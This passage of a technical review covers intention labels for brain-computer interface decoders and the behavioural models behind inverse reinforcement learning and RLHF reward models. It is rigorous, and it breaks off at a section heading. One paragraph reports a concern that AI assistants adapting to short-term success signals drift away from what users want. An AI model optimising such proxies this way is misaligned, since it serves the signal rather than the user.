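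Neither method applies directly to an implanted cursor or speech interface, where the user acts without waiting for a flash or a tone. Consistency can still work if the set of goals is manageable and the user keeps to one goal for a while. If researchers cannot list the goals, mutual information remains an option for interfaces with few settings. Error responses are most useful alongside another method, particularly when each action is distinct and the user is watching.

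Most of this evidence comes from healthy volunteers who could have completed an ordinary calibration. An implanted user who can follow instructions may need less than a minute of calibration to control a cursor. Methods without labels are more useful to people who tire quickly or cannot confirm that they have understood the task, but Sosulski and Tangermann's method worked least well on recordings from people with ALS.

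## Where assumed intentions fail and how to detect it

Implanted interfaces still rely mainly on assumed intentions, which can be wrong without anyone noticing. Merel and colleagues distinguish three ways the label can differ from what the user is trying to do: a fixed distortion, random variation, and an error that depends on the situation.

### Which wrong labels do harm

Suppose a user imagines moving a mouse on a desk that stands at an angle, and so attempts every movement 20 degrees clockwise of the direction to the target. Write o for the label, which points at the target, and m for the attempted movement. A fixed distortion means that m = Do, with the same matrix D at every moment (here a rotation). With E for the electrodes' tuning, the recorded activity is

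r = Em + noise = (ED)o + noise

The calibration data depend only on the product ED, so the fit cannot separate the distortion from the tuning. It doesn't need to, because it learns to turn the activity for aiming 20 degrees clockwise of the target into movement straight at the target. When Merel and colleagues simulated such distortions, the cursor moved the same way as it did without them.

There are two limits. If D makes vertical attempts a tenth as strong as horizontal ones, the vertical signal may be too weak to distinguish from noise. And if the user drops the habit after calibration, the decoder will keep correcting for it.

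To study random variation, Merel and colleagues made the simulated user attempt a mixture of the label and a random vector, with the two equally large at a noise level of 100%. For both the cursor and the 26-joint arm, performance worsened gradually as noise increased, but control did not collapse. Random errors have no consistent direction, so they largely cancel in the term RᵀV, but they lower the gain. If m = o + ε and the random part ε is as strong as o, the best linear estimate of o is m/2, even with perfect recordings. More electrodes would not help, because the random part reaches them through the same tuning as the rest of the attempted movement.

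An error that depends on the situation is harder to absorb. For example, a user's attempts might be 30 degrees clockwise of the target on the right half of the screen and 30 degrees anticlockwise on the left, perhaps because the imagined arm swings differently on each side. If calibration covers both halves equally, the two errors cancel in the fit, and the cursor sets off 30 degrees off target on both halves, at 87% of the intended speed (the cosine of 30 degrees). If all the calibration targets are on the right, the decoder learns to turn every command 30 degrees anticlockwise. Control is then perfect on the right, but the cursor sets off 60 degrees off target on the left.

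Merel and colleagues describe this kind of error but did not simulate it. They expect it to do little harm, and speculate that moderate errors of this kind may be no worse than random ones. Their reasoning is that a reach consists of many small decisions, and they see no obvious reason why the next small movement a user intends should differ systematically from the assumed one. This is plausible for a person moving a cursor across an empty screen, but systematic differences do arise in several situations.

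### Detours and obstacles

The assumption that a user wants to move straight to the target fails most clearly when there is an obstacle to steer around. The direction the user intends then differs greatly from the assumed one, by an amount that depends on where the cursor is.

Gilja and colleagues tested a monkey on such a task. The monkey had to move a cursor from the centre of the screen to a target on the left or right and hold it there for half a second. On some trials, the direct path was blocked by a barrier that the cursor was not allowed to touch. The monkey succeeded on 77% of trials with its arm and 75% with ReFIT, but ReFIT was slower, averaging 1,253 milliseconds compared with 932 for the arm. With the ordinary Kalman filter, the monkey could not do the task and soon gave up.

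The researchers had fitted the ReFIT decoder to movements between the centre and eight surrounding targets, with labels that always pointed straight at the target, and they did not change it for the obstacle task. It could still produce curved paths because the straight-line assumption is used only to make the training labels. The running decoder turns the current neural activity into a velocity and receives no information about targets or barriers. A curved path is a series of short movements in different directions, and the training data contained examples of all the main directions. The labels therefore need to be right only for the training movements. The neural activity for "up" must also be much the same when going around a barrier as when heading to a target at the top of the screen.

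The evidence comes from one monkey. Only some trials had a barrier, so similar overall success rates could hide a difference on those trials. Still, a decoder that could only go straight would have failed at this task.

The result would be different if the researchers had made their labels during the detours. Suppose a user always avoids obstacles by heading 60 degrees anticlockwise of the target for the first half of a reach and straight at it for the second half. Straight-line labels are then 60 degrees off in the first half and correct in the second. If the targets lie evenly in all directions, a decoder fitted to both halves by least squares turns every command 30 degrees clockwise. If the user detoured equally often on each side, the rotations would cancel and the decoder would lose only a quarter of its gain. Refitting during ordinary computer use is therefore riskier than calibrating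 on an empty screen, because the user may habitually detour around something on the screen, such as a menu that opens when the cursor touches it.

How wrong a straight-line label is during a detour may also depend on where the electrodes are. In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) analysed recordings from a monkey whose hand had to set off in a different direction from its final target in 79% of trials, because of barriers or distractors. From activity around the start of the movement, they identified which of seven directions the target was in with 97.2% accuracy using the dorsal premotor cortex, an area involved in planning, and 90.1% using the primary motor cortex. Before the signal to move, the figures were 59.2% and 31.4%. On straight reaches, the two areas gave similar results. Motor areas thus carry information about both the final goal and the immediate movement, in different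 proportions. Either can be called the "intention", but a velocity decoder needs the immediate movement.

### Lapses, hesitation and changes of mind

When a user stops attending to the task, their activity has no consistent relation to the labels. If this happens in a tenth of the time bins, those bins contribute almost nothing to RᵀV, and the decoder's gain falls by up to 10%, but its directions stay right on average. Hesitation is worse if it always happens in the same situation. For example, a user who pauses near every target to check that it is the right one gives the decoder resting activity labeled "move". A rule that sets the label to zero on the target does not cover a pause just outside it.

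Gontier and colleagues looked for signs of poor control in the neural activity of four people with spinal cord injuries as they steered a cursor to targets. They classed control as erroneous whenever the cursor was moving away from the target. A simple classifier distinguished these periods from correct control better than chance. The activity changed at least 80 milliseconds before the errors began. In that interval and during the errors, the direction to the target was harder to reconstruct from the recordings than during correct control.

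This could mean that the participants' attention lapsed, or that they saw the error coming. The researchers lean towards the second explanation, because activity before errors resembled activity during errors in three of the four people. But neural activity moves the cursor, so some change before an error is inevitable. The decoder also smoothed firing rates with a filter lasting 440 milliseconds, which would delay the effect of any activity that sent the cursor off course.

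Another possibility, which matters more for labelling, is that the participant briefly wanted to do something else. Gontier and colleagues measured intent by the direction to the target and defined errors by distance from it, so this participant would appear to have less motor intent even if the recordings reflected the new intention perfectly. The researchers acknowledge that their definition of an error is imperfect, since a cursor that circles the target counts as correct as long as the circle is shrinking. They confirmed that the cursor's heading was further from the target direction during errors, but this check also assumes that the participant wanted to go straight to the target.

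In many sessions, errors tended to go in one direction, which changed from day to day. This suggests a bias in that day's decoder more than wandering attention, which would not be expected to favour the upper left of the screen one day and another corner the next. The classifier also picked out errors in other directions and ignored correct movements in the biased one, so it was detecting more than this bias.

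When users change their minds, the amount of harm depends on how long each command lasts. With a velocity decoder, the user can redirect the cursor at any time, so only the labels for the abandoned movement are wrong. Li and colleagues' interface reads the target once and leaves the rest of the movement to a robot. If the user then chooses another object, the robot will still move smoothly to the first one.

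### Users with a wrong idea of how the cursor responds

The two monkeys mentioned earlier compensated for delayed feedback by predicting where the cursor currently was, so the delay itself need not cause systematic error. But the prediction depends on how the animal expects the cursor to respond to its neural activity, and that expectation may be wrong. *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control* estimates how much of the cursor's error this mismatch explains.

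The interface computes the cursor's new state x (its position and velocity) from the old state and the neural activity r:

x_t = A x_{t−1} + B r_t + b

The researchers assumed that the monkey uses an equation of the same form with its own values, A′, B′ and b′, which they call its internal model. They looked for values that would make the monkey's commands take the cursor straight to the target from the last position the monkey could have seen. They then tested these values on trials left out of the fit. Errors in direction were about 65% smaller according to the internal model than on the screen (70% in one monkey and 59% in the other). On some trials where the cursor took a roundabout route, the monkey was aiming at the target throughout, according to the internal model.

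A wrong expectation about how neural activity moves the cursor can spoil some movements and leave others intact. Suppose activity on electrode 1 pushes the cursor right and activity on electrode 2 pushes it up, but the monkey behaves as if electrode 2 pushed it diagonally up and to the right. To go straight up, the monkey will raise the activity on electrode 2 and lower it on electrode 1 to cancel the expected rightward push. Because electrode 2 doesn't actually push the cursor right, the cursor goes up and to the left, 35 degrees off course. Movements to the right use only electrode 1, so they come out correctly.

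The method assumes that the monkey aims straight at the target, so its finding of straight aiming could be an artifact of that assumption. Three checks address this. The predictions on new trials did not use the target's position. Shuffling the part of the neural activity that did not affect the cursor left the cursor's movements unchanged, but the internal model no longer explained the errors. A simulated monkey with a correct internal model and realistic neural noise did not produce the same result. These checks show that the recordings contained consistent information about the target that the decoder was not using. They do not establish that the monkey always wanted the straight path, because a fixed distortion in its aim would have become part of B′.

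The statistics would look much the same whether the monkey's expectation was wrong or the decoder was badly fitted. The best evidence for an expectation comes from experiments in which the researchers changed how part of one monkey's neural activity moved the cursor. The estimated internal model shifted towards the new arrangement as the monkey practised and shifted back when the researchers restored the old one, though some mismatch remained throughout.

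The result about direction supports using straight-line labels for calibration. These labels assume that the monkey is trying to reach the target, and it apparently still was when the cursor strayed. Refitting on them would bring the decoder closer to what the monkey expected.

The result for speed is less favourable, because the estimated intended speeds were higher than the cursor's speed during movement and lower while the monkey was trying to hold still. ReFIT's labels keep the decoded speed, so they would be too slow in the middle of a reach. Merel and colleagues had thought this kind of systematic, situation-dependent error unlikely. These monkeys still reached nearly all their targets, usually in less than a second, but the error may explain why people benefited from a speed curve that made fast commands faster and kept slow ones slow.

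### Scoring a decoder against its own assumption

Researchers usually evaluate a decoder on recorded data by fitting it to some trials and measuring how well it predicts the labels on others. When the labels come from an intention model, the score measures agreement with that model. Holding out trials keeps overfitting from inflating the score, but the held-out labels rest on the same assumption about intent.

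Such a score can even be better for the wrong decoder. For the user who made every detour anticlockwise, with noise-free recordings and labels of length 1, a decoder that reproduces the attempted movements exactly has a mean squared error of 0.50 against the straight-line labels (1 in the first half of each reach and 0 in the second). The decoder fitted to those labels has an error of only 0.25, although it turns every command by 30 degrees and would send the cursor off course on an empty screen.

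A score on recorded data can mislead even if the labels are right. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* cites a study in which a Kalman filter predicted recorded movements best with 150-millisecond time bins but gave the best live control with 20-millisecond bins, presumably because shorter bins let users correct errors sooner.

A better test checks the decoder against evidence that does not come from the intention model. Researchers can ask the user to trace a displayed curve, which gives the intended direction at each point. They can also check outcomes, such as whether the cursor hit the barrier. An instruction is still only evidence of intention, but it fails in different ways from a straight-line rule, so agreement between the two is stronger evidence than either alone.

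### What speed and success measure

Live control avoids this circularity, because the user either reaches the target or does not. But speed and success also depend on the gain, which a new labelling rule usually changes. In simulations from *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model*, each of five further rounds of refitting lowered the gain and increased the smoothing, with no sign of levelling off, even when the labels were perfect. A cursor can therefore become sluggish after several refits even if the labels are correct.

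The same question applies to how Gontier and colleagues used their classifier. Whenever it detected an error during live control, the software cut the cursor's speed to 30% of the decoded value. Of the three participants who tried this, P2 improved on every measure. C2, who had reached an average of only 37% of targets in earlier sessions, reached more of them, but his paths were no straighter. P4 was already close to a perfect score and did not improve significantly on several measures. P2 also did better on a task that required clicking and dragging, although the classifier had been trained only on simple reaches.

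The benefit might come from a slower cursor and have little to do with detecting errors. The researchers think this unlikely because the reduction in average speed was often not significant. But with only four to seven sessions per participant, they could easily have missed a real reduction. A stronger control would slow the cursor equally often at random moments. If the classifier is responsible for the improvement, random slowing should help less.

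Researchers can isolate the quality of the directions by giving all the decoders the same gain and smoothing, or by tuning these separately for each decoder before comparing them. They can also look at the cursor's initial direction. In the two monkeys, new visual information took at least 100 milliseconds to affect the recorded neurons, so for about that long after the cursor starts moving, its direction does not reflect corrections the user makes after seeing it move. Later in the reach, a skilled user can hide a decoder's errors by steering against them.

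### Simulated users

In a simulation, researchers know the intention exactly, but only because they specified it themselves. Simulation is reasonable for comparing methods of updating a decoder, as Merel and colleagues did, but it cannot show that people behave as an intention model assumes. The 60-day comparison of recalibration methods has the same limitation.

A simulated user is more convincing if it has predicted something new. The piecewise-linear model did so for new settings of gain and smoothing, though less well at the edge of the range. For one participant, it predicted faster and straighter movements at the lowest smoothing than the participant made. The researchers also had to refit it for every session because the noise in the recordings varied so much. All the tests used targets on an open screen, so they don't show how the same people would behave around obstacles or while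 reading.

Another option is to put a real person in the loop. *Principled BCI Decoder Design and Parameter Selection Using a Feedback Control Model* describes a simulator, built by Cunningham and colleagues, in which an able-bodied volunteer moves an arm, software turns the movement into artificial neural activity, and a decoder turns that activity into cursor movement. The volunteer sees the cursor and reacts to it. Researchers could use such a set-up to check an intention model directly by comparing its labels with the person's measured movements. They could add obstacles or distractions and see where the two differ. The results would apply to people with working arms, who may not steer the way someone who has been paralysed for years does.

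### When software completes the movement

Some newer brain-computer interfaces add an AI assistant that guesses the user's goal and helps to reach it. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes one developed by Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues. It decodes movement from EEG, and an AI system with a camera tracks the decoded movements and helps to guide a cursor or a robotic arm. Three able-bodied people and one who was paralysed from the waist down used it to move a cursor to eight targets and, with the arm, four blocks to set positions. All four were faster with the assistant. The paralysed participant moved the blocks in about six and a half minutes with the assistant and could not complete the task without it. A review, *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, adds that the rate of reaching cursor targets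 rose 2.1-fold in the able-bodied participants and 3.9-fold in the paralysed one, who succeeded at 93% of the block task with the assistant.

For the person using it, this is a large improvement. It doesn't follow that the system had become better at reading his intentions from his brain activity. Success in such a task is a product of two probabilities:

P(success) = P(right object) × P(movement completed | right object)

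Suppose a decoder picks the right block 60% of the time, and the user can then complete 30% of the movements unaided. The success rate is 18%. If an assistant completes 95% of the movements, success rises to 57%, although the decoder is no better. An assistant may also improve the choice of block by using the scene. If only one block is out of place, it can infer what to do without any brain signal.

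To separate these factors, Li and colleagues used neural recordings from monkeys to direct a simulated robotic arm trained to grasp one of three coloured cubes. Each arrangement of cubes appeared in training with each cube as the target, so the arm could not infer the target from the camera images. In 30 test scenes, it approached the right cube every time and lifted it 27 times. The researchers then changed only the neural recording, replacing it with one from a trial in a different direction. The arm never grasped the original target. In 16 scenes the new recording pointed at another cube, and the arm lifted that cube in 13 and nothing in the other three, so the neural signal was evidently determining the choice.

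The same study shows that the success rate is a poor measure of decoding. The researchers passed the output of one fixed neural decoder to the robot in three formats. In the 30 scenes, the robot chose the right cube every time with all three, but it completed 27, 21 or 19 grasps depending on the format. Over all 132 test scenes, completion ranged from 65% to 81%. The best format was a list of 128 numbers summarising the neural activity. The robot did about equally well when the researchers replaced each list with the average for its direction, so it was not benefiting from finer detail about what the monkey intended on that trial. No monkey or person controlled the arm live, so the study cannot show how a user would respond to the robot's mistakes.

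Nagarajan (2026), in *Slow-Fast Brain-Computer Interfaces*, proposes two further tests. The first keeps the decoded signal the same and varies only the assistance, so any change in the result must come from the assistant. The second reduces the assistance to see how much performance remains. Nagarajan is particularly concerned about assistants that adapt to signs of short-term success, such as quick acceptance or low effort, and gradually diverge from what the user wants. The article is conceptual and reports no experiments, so how often this happens is unknown. Users may care about the difference even when the task gets done. *Semi-Autonomous Robotic Arm Reaching With Hybrid Gaze–Brain Machine Interface* cites research in which highly autonomous systems outperformed direct brain control but users preferred to have more control.

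An assistant can also contaminate the training labels. Methods that work back from a click to infer intent assume the user chose where the cursor ended up. If an assistant pulled the cursor to the target it guessed and the user accepted the result to save effort, the label records the assistant's guess. A decoder refitted on such labels will agree with the assistant more often, which can be mistaken for an improvement in inferring the user's intent.

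### A checking procedure

These tests can be combined into a routine that fits into a few sessions:

1. **Restrict the labels.** Make them from movements on an open screen, with a known target and a user who has confirmed that they understand the task. Leave out the first tenth of a second or so after a target appears, when the user cannot yet have reacted to it.
2. **Look for patterns in the errors.** Plot the angle between the decoder's output and the label against the cursor's position, its distance from the target, the direction of movement and the time since the start. A constant angle should disappear after refitting, and scatter without a pattern mostly costs gain. An angle that changes with the situation suggests that either the intention model or the decoder is wrong there.
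3. **Break the assumption on purpose.** Ask the user to trace a curve, go around a barrier or stop halfway, and score the result by the instruction. Do this without refitting the decoder.
4. **Equalise the handling.** Give the decoders under comparison the same gain and smoothing, alternate them without telling the user which is running, and record the initial heading as well as speed and success.
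5. **Test any assistant separately.** Replay the same scene with neural activity from a trial with a different goal. If the system still goes for the original goal, the assistant is choosing it. Then turn the assistance down in steps.
6. **Ask the user.** Users can say that they were trying to avoid something, had changed their mind or were waiting for an instruction.

Step 2 alone cannot distinguish a wrong intention model from a poor decoder. If the pattern persists after a refit with more data, and the user also fails there when tracing an instructed path, the decoder is the more likely cause. If the user traces the path well, the straight-line label is probably wrong in that situation, and it is safer to leave those time bins out of the next calibration.

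## What reward inference assumes about people

A researcher can test whether a user wants to move straight to the target by putting a barrier in the way and watching how the cursor moves. Assumptions like this are harder to test in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), where the goal is unknown and only the behavioural model connects it to what people do.

### Three models of how people choose

An IRL problem specifies the possible states s, the actions a the person can take, and the probability that each action leads from one state to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. The observer also has the person's policy, or enough recorded choices to estimate it, and has to find the reward function R. The usual models rate an action by Q*(s, a), the total discounted reward the person can expect from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward.

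Most algorithms use one of three behavioural models, which Skalse and Abate (2023) define in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

| Model | What the person does in state s | Early example |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Takes only actions with the highest Q*(s, a) | Ng and Russell, 2000 |
| Boltzmann rationality | Takes action a with probability proportional to exp(β Q*(s, a)) | Ramachandran and Amir, 2007 |
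| Maximum causal entropy | Follows the policy that maximises the expected discounted sum of R + αH | Ziebart, 2010 |

Here β is the rationality constant and α is a weight. H is the entropy of the person's choice, which is zero if they always do the same thing and highest if they take every action equally often.

If we assume that people choose optimally, a second-best choice has a probability of zero, so a single mistake rules out the person's true reward function. Boltzmann rationality allows mistakes but makes them less likely the more reward they lose. A person with β = 0 chooses at random, and their behaviour approaches optimality as β grows.

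Maximum causal entropy also leads to an exponential rule, but the values in it allow for the person's later choices being random too. A state is worth

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/α)

where the sum runs over the available actions and Q includes the value of later states, computed in the same way. Suppose one road leads to a town with a single restaurant worth 1, another leads to a town with two restaurants worth 1 each, and α and β are both 1. A Boltzmann-rational person takes each road half the time, because the best restaurant is equally good in both towns. Under maximum causal entropy, the first town is worth 1 and the second 1 + log 2, or about 1.69, so the person takes the second road two times out of three. An observer who saw those choices and assumed Boltzmann rationality would conclude that the second town had a better restaurant.

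"Causal" means that the entropy at each step depends only on what the person can know by then, as *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains. The 2008 version lacked this restriction. *Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the two versions are identical if the outcome of every action is certain.

To fit such a model, researchers often write the reward as a weighted sum of features, such as a route's length, hills and scenery. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of travel behaviour research, explains how to adjust the weights. If people's real trips contain more scenery than the model predicts, the weight on scenery goes up, and if they contain less, it goes down. The fit is complete when the real and predicted trips match on every feature. A match does not show that people choose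 in the assumed way, because the procedure would also fit the weights to habitual or mistaken trips.

### Where the randomness comes from

Economists arrived at the same exponential rule by another route. Daniel McFadden used it for single choices in 1973, and John Rust extended it to sequences of choices in 1987. In their models, people always take the action that is best for them, but its value includes a part ε(a) that they know and the observer does not. If these hidden parts are independent and follow a particular bell-like curve, the extreme value distribution, the choices look to the observer like

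P(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/σ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/σ)

where σ measures how much the hidden parts vary. Rawat and Rust show that this matches the maximum-entropy rule exactly, with σ in place of α. The entropy term equals the average benefit that people get from the considerations the observer can't see. In the example with two towns, the town with two restaurants is worth more because on any given day one of them may have something the person particularly wants.

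IRL researchers usually treat the entropy as something the person values directly. Rawat and Rust find it unclear why people would care about the entropy of their own policies, though they mention a model in which it represents the cost of gathering information before a choice. The formula can also describe a cautious observer, who follows the principle of maximum entropy and chooses the least committal distribution that fits the data. This limits how bad the observer's predictions can be.

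These interpretations predict the same choices but can call for different help. Suppose a commuter takes the train four days out of five and the bus on the fifth. If taking the bus is a mistake, an assistant should remind them about the train. If they take the bus when it rains because the stop has a shelter, the assistant shouldn't interfere. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* notes more generally that two methods can produce the same policy even though the reward and the randomness mean different things in each.

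### Choosing between two AI outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its outputs. A labeller sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the one they think is better. A reward model, usually a neural network, learns to give each response a score that predicts these choices. The AI system then learns to produce responses with high scores.

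The usual link between scores and choices is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It is Boltzmann rationality with two options and β = 1:

P(A over B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) gives the training loss as the negative logarithm of this probability for the response the labeller chose, averaged over all comparisons. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that economists call the same formula a binary logit.

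Suppose someone picks A over B 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so

β (r_A − r_B) = log 4 ≈ 1.39

If β is 1, A is worth 1.39 more than B. If β is 0.5, the difference is 2.77, because a less reliable person needs a larger difference in value to choose this consistently. The choices determine only the product of β and the difference in value, so an increase in one can be offset by a decrease in the other.

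The scale matters when a decision affects several people, though not for ranking one person's options. Suppose Ann picks A 80% of the time and Ben picks B 70% of the time. With β = 1 for both, A is worth 1.39 more to Ann and B is worth 0.85 more to Ben, so A gives the higher total. If Ben's β is 0.5 instead, B is worth 1.69 more to him and gives the higher total. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that standard methods fix β at one value for all feedback, and proposes letting it vary with context to counter cognitive biases. This still requires judging where people choose less reliably.

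Real comparisons can also violate the model. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) gives the example of people who prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, perhaps because a different quality decides each comparison. If each preference holds 60% of the time, the model would need A to score 0.41 above B, B to score 0.41 above C, and C to score 0.41 above A, which is impossible. The best fit gives all three the same score and predicts 50% for every comparison.

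Pooling choices from different labellers can also hide disagreement between them. If 80% pick A over B, everyone may mildly prefer A, or four fifths may strongly prefer A and the rest strongly prefer B. A reward model fitted to the pooled choices gives the same answer in both cases, so fitting it implicitly decides how to weigh one group against the other. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* cites a proof that when labellers differ, pairwise choices can't recover the distribution of their preferences, and that recovering it takes rankings of at least three responses.

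### Many rewards fit the same behaviour

If a person's reward is zero everywhere, every policy is optimal, so this reward function is consistent with anything they do. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, the paper that introduced the problem, Ng and Russell worked out the full set of reward functions that make an observed policy optimal. They suggested choosing the one under which that policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. This gives a definite answer, but the observed behaviour is equally consistent with every other reward function in the set.

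Boltzmann rationality rules out the zero reward for anyone who doesn't choose at random. It still reveals only differences between the values of actions:

log [P(a | s) / P(a′ | s)] = β [Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)]

Different rewards can produce the same differences. Let Φ be any function that gives each state a number, and let s′ be the state that follows s. The change known as potential shaping is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

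Potential-based shaping assigns each state a number Φ. When a person moves between states, it changes their reward by adding the new state's Φ, multiplied by the discount factor, and subtracting the old state's Φ. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) proves that this never changes which policies are optimal. Apart from positive rescaling, it is the only change to the reward that is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policies in every environment.

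Suppose a person can take the left road to a café or the right road to a park, and they value sitting in the café at 1 and everything else at 0. If Φ is 1 for the café and 0 elsewhere, and γ = 1, the new reward is 1 for taking the left road and 0 for sitting in the café. Under both rewards, going left is worth 1 more in total than going right, so they predict the same choices. But the new reward describes someone who enjoys the road and doesn't care about the café.

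The difference shows up if roadworks swap the destinations, so that the left road now leads to the park. A person who likes the café will switch to the right road, while one who likes the left road will stay on it. If the second reward had attached its 1 to arriving at the café, it would still apply after the swap. But many IRL methods estimate a reward for each state and action, so they can attach the value to the road that used to lead there. Rawat and Rust describe an extreme case in which the inferred reward is the logarithm of how often the person takes each action, which fits any behaviour perfectly by treating every habit as a preference.

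More observations from before the roadworks would not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) sets out the theorem that behaviour in a single environment determines the reward only up to this kind of shaping, however much data there is. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that two environments are enough to determine the reward up to a constant if actions have sufficiently different consequences in them. The alternative is to assume the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. With 100 states and 4 actions, there are 400 rewards to find but only 300 independent choice probabilities, so one anchor per state supplies the missing 100 numbers. A wrong anchor still gives a perfect fit to past behaviour but can make predictions about new situations wrong. Some predictions, however, hold whichever fitting reward is true.

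The observer also has to know what the person believes. If the café lover hasn't heard about the roadworks and takes the left road, an observer who doesn't know this will conclude that they like the road. Economists usually assume that people's beliefs are accurate. If researchers know the goal, they can estimate the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players that assumed servers want to win the game and estimated how they thought the direction of a serve affected their chances. The estimates of how monkeys expected a cursor to respond came from the same kind of reasoning.

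### Separating goals from biases

If a person chooses sensibly, watching them before and after the roadworks shows whether they like the café or the road. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop the assumption that people choose sensibly. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and so contains all of the person's biases. They assume the observer knows the person's whole policy, which is what the person would do in every possible situation. The observer must then split that policy into a planner and a reward function.

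Three ways of doing this always work:

| Kind of agent | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the person takes, 0 for the others |
| Indifferent | Follows the person's policy whatever the reward | 0 for everything |

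Suppose the person always goes to the café, even after the roadworks. According to the first account, they are doing exactly what they want. According to the second, they are making the worst possible choice every time, and a helpful assistant should keep them away from the café. According to the third, they don't care where they go. More observation can't decide between these accounts, because they all predict the same behaviour in every situation. The indifferent planner would follow the same policy if its zero reward were replaced with any other, so behaviour alone can't rule out any reward function.

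An assistant with no further information can't choose a policy that is safe for every possible reward either. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem about regret, which is how much worse the assistant does than the best policy for the person's true reward. For every policy the assistant might follow, some reward function makes the assistant's regret at least half the maximum possible.

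Preferring the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do, doesn't rule out the anti-rational café lover, even though that explanation looks needlessly complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. Every pair that fits must generate the person's policy, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three pairs in the table need only that program and a few extra lines, so they are among the simplest explanations available.

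A realistic account would probably be longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they were willing to pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A planner has to reproduce such differences and also distinguish which part of each decision was a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a realistic account is longer, and support this with arguments about how much people's judgments of rationality vary. Their result about opposites is firmer. Adding two minus signs turns any planner and reward into an anti-planner and the negative reward, so even if the true account were short, its opposite would be almost as short.

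The result depends on the programming language, since one could design a language that expresses the right answer in a single character. But the designer would need to know the answer already. Measuring running time as well as program length doesn't help. If the planner and the reward must be about equally complex, other false pairs still qualify.

Hardly anyone would believe the anti-rational account. The theorem shows that we reject it because of an assumption about people. We need the same kind of assumption to settle cases where opinions differ, such as whether someone who smokes every day enjoys it or wants to stop and keeps failing.

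Iturrate and colleagues faced a similar tie in the EEG task with a cursor on a line and broke it partly by assuming that brain responses to errors have more power.

### What assumptions and extra evidence can add

Armstrong and Mindermann call such an assumption "normative" when it concerns what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They point out that people constantly judge one another's preferences and mistakes, and often agree. Since the theorem applies to people too, people must share assumptions they did not learn from observing behaviour alone. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small set of these assumptions, together with enough data, would determine the rest. For instance, assuming that people do better than chance at getting what they want would exclude both the anti-rational and the indifferent accounts, but it would not be enough to identify which of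 a person's habits are biases.

Another reply is to study people whose goals are known. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and proposes learning the behavioural model from cases where the reward is known. Calibration with instructed targets does much the same for a user's neural activity. The method assumes that people make the same kinds of mistakes when pursuing their own goals as when carrying out an assigned task. This may hold for steering a cursor, but is less certain for smoking or saving money, where people struggle partly because they want two things at once.

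Armstrong and Mindermann also consider examining the process that produces a decision. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand that only one unlikely hand can beat. Bob is betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has the better hand. In this situation, the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. If Alice were a computer program, we could check whether she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, or estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls when it is below one half.

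That works only if the program's variables mean what their names suggest. Electrodes in motor cortex record part of the decision directly, but the recordings are unlabeled, so researchers need a model of intention to interpret them.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses a user who repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities. The user may have a fixed bias, for example noticing only 90% of successes and mistaking 30% of failures for successes. If two restaurants are good 80% and 50% of the time, this user experiences them as good 78% and 60% of the time. Their choices then follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased user whose restaurants really are good 78% and 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user it is, however long they watch. An observer who also recorded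 the quality of each meal would have more evidence.

Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the user already believes. In the model, the more confident the user is in an option, the more likely they are to mistake its failure for a success. To test for the bias, the observer makes the user's favourite option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on it, while a biased user who was confident enough at the start keeps choosing it. Biechy and colleagues prove that, with a finite number of failures, the observer can make the user's next choice as reliable a test as desired. It is still unknown whether passive observation could also reveal this bias.

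The same test can fail for a fixed bias. If the biased user misses some successes but recognises every failure, a run of failures looks the same to both users. The proof also assumes that the observer knows the user's initial beliefs and that the user chooses according to a specific rule. To run the test, an assistant has to give someone bad results on purpose, which may be acceptable for film recommendations but not for medical advice.

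People correct some mistakes on their own as they learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) deals with people who are still finding out what they like, so their early choices are poor evidence of their preferences. If they learn well, an observer can rely more on their later choices. That would be a mistake with a user who has confirmation bias, because Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user may settle permanently on a worse option.

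### A cursor's heading as a Boltzmann-rational choice

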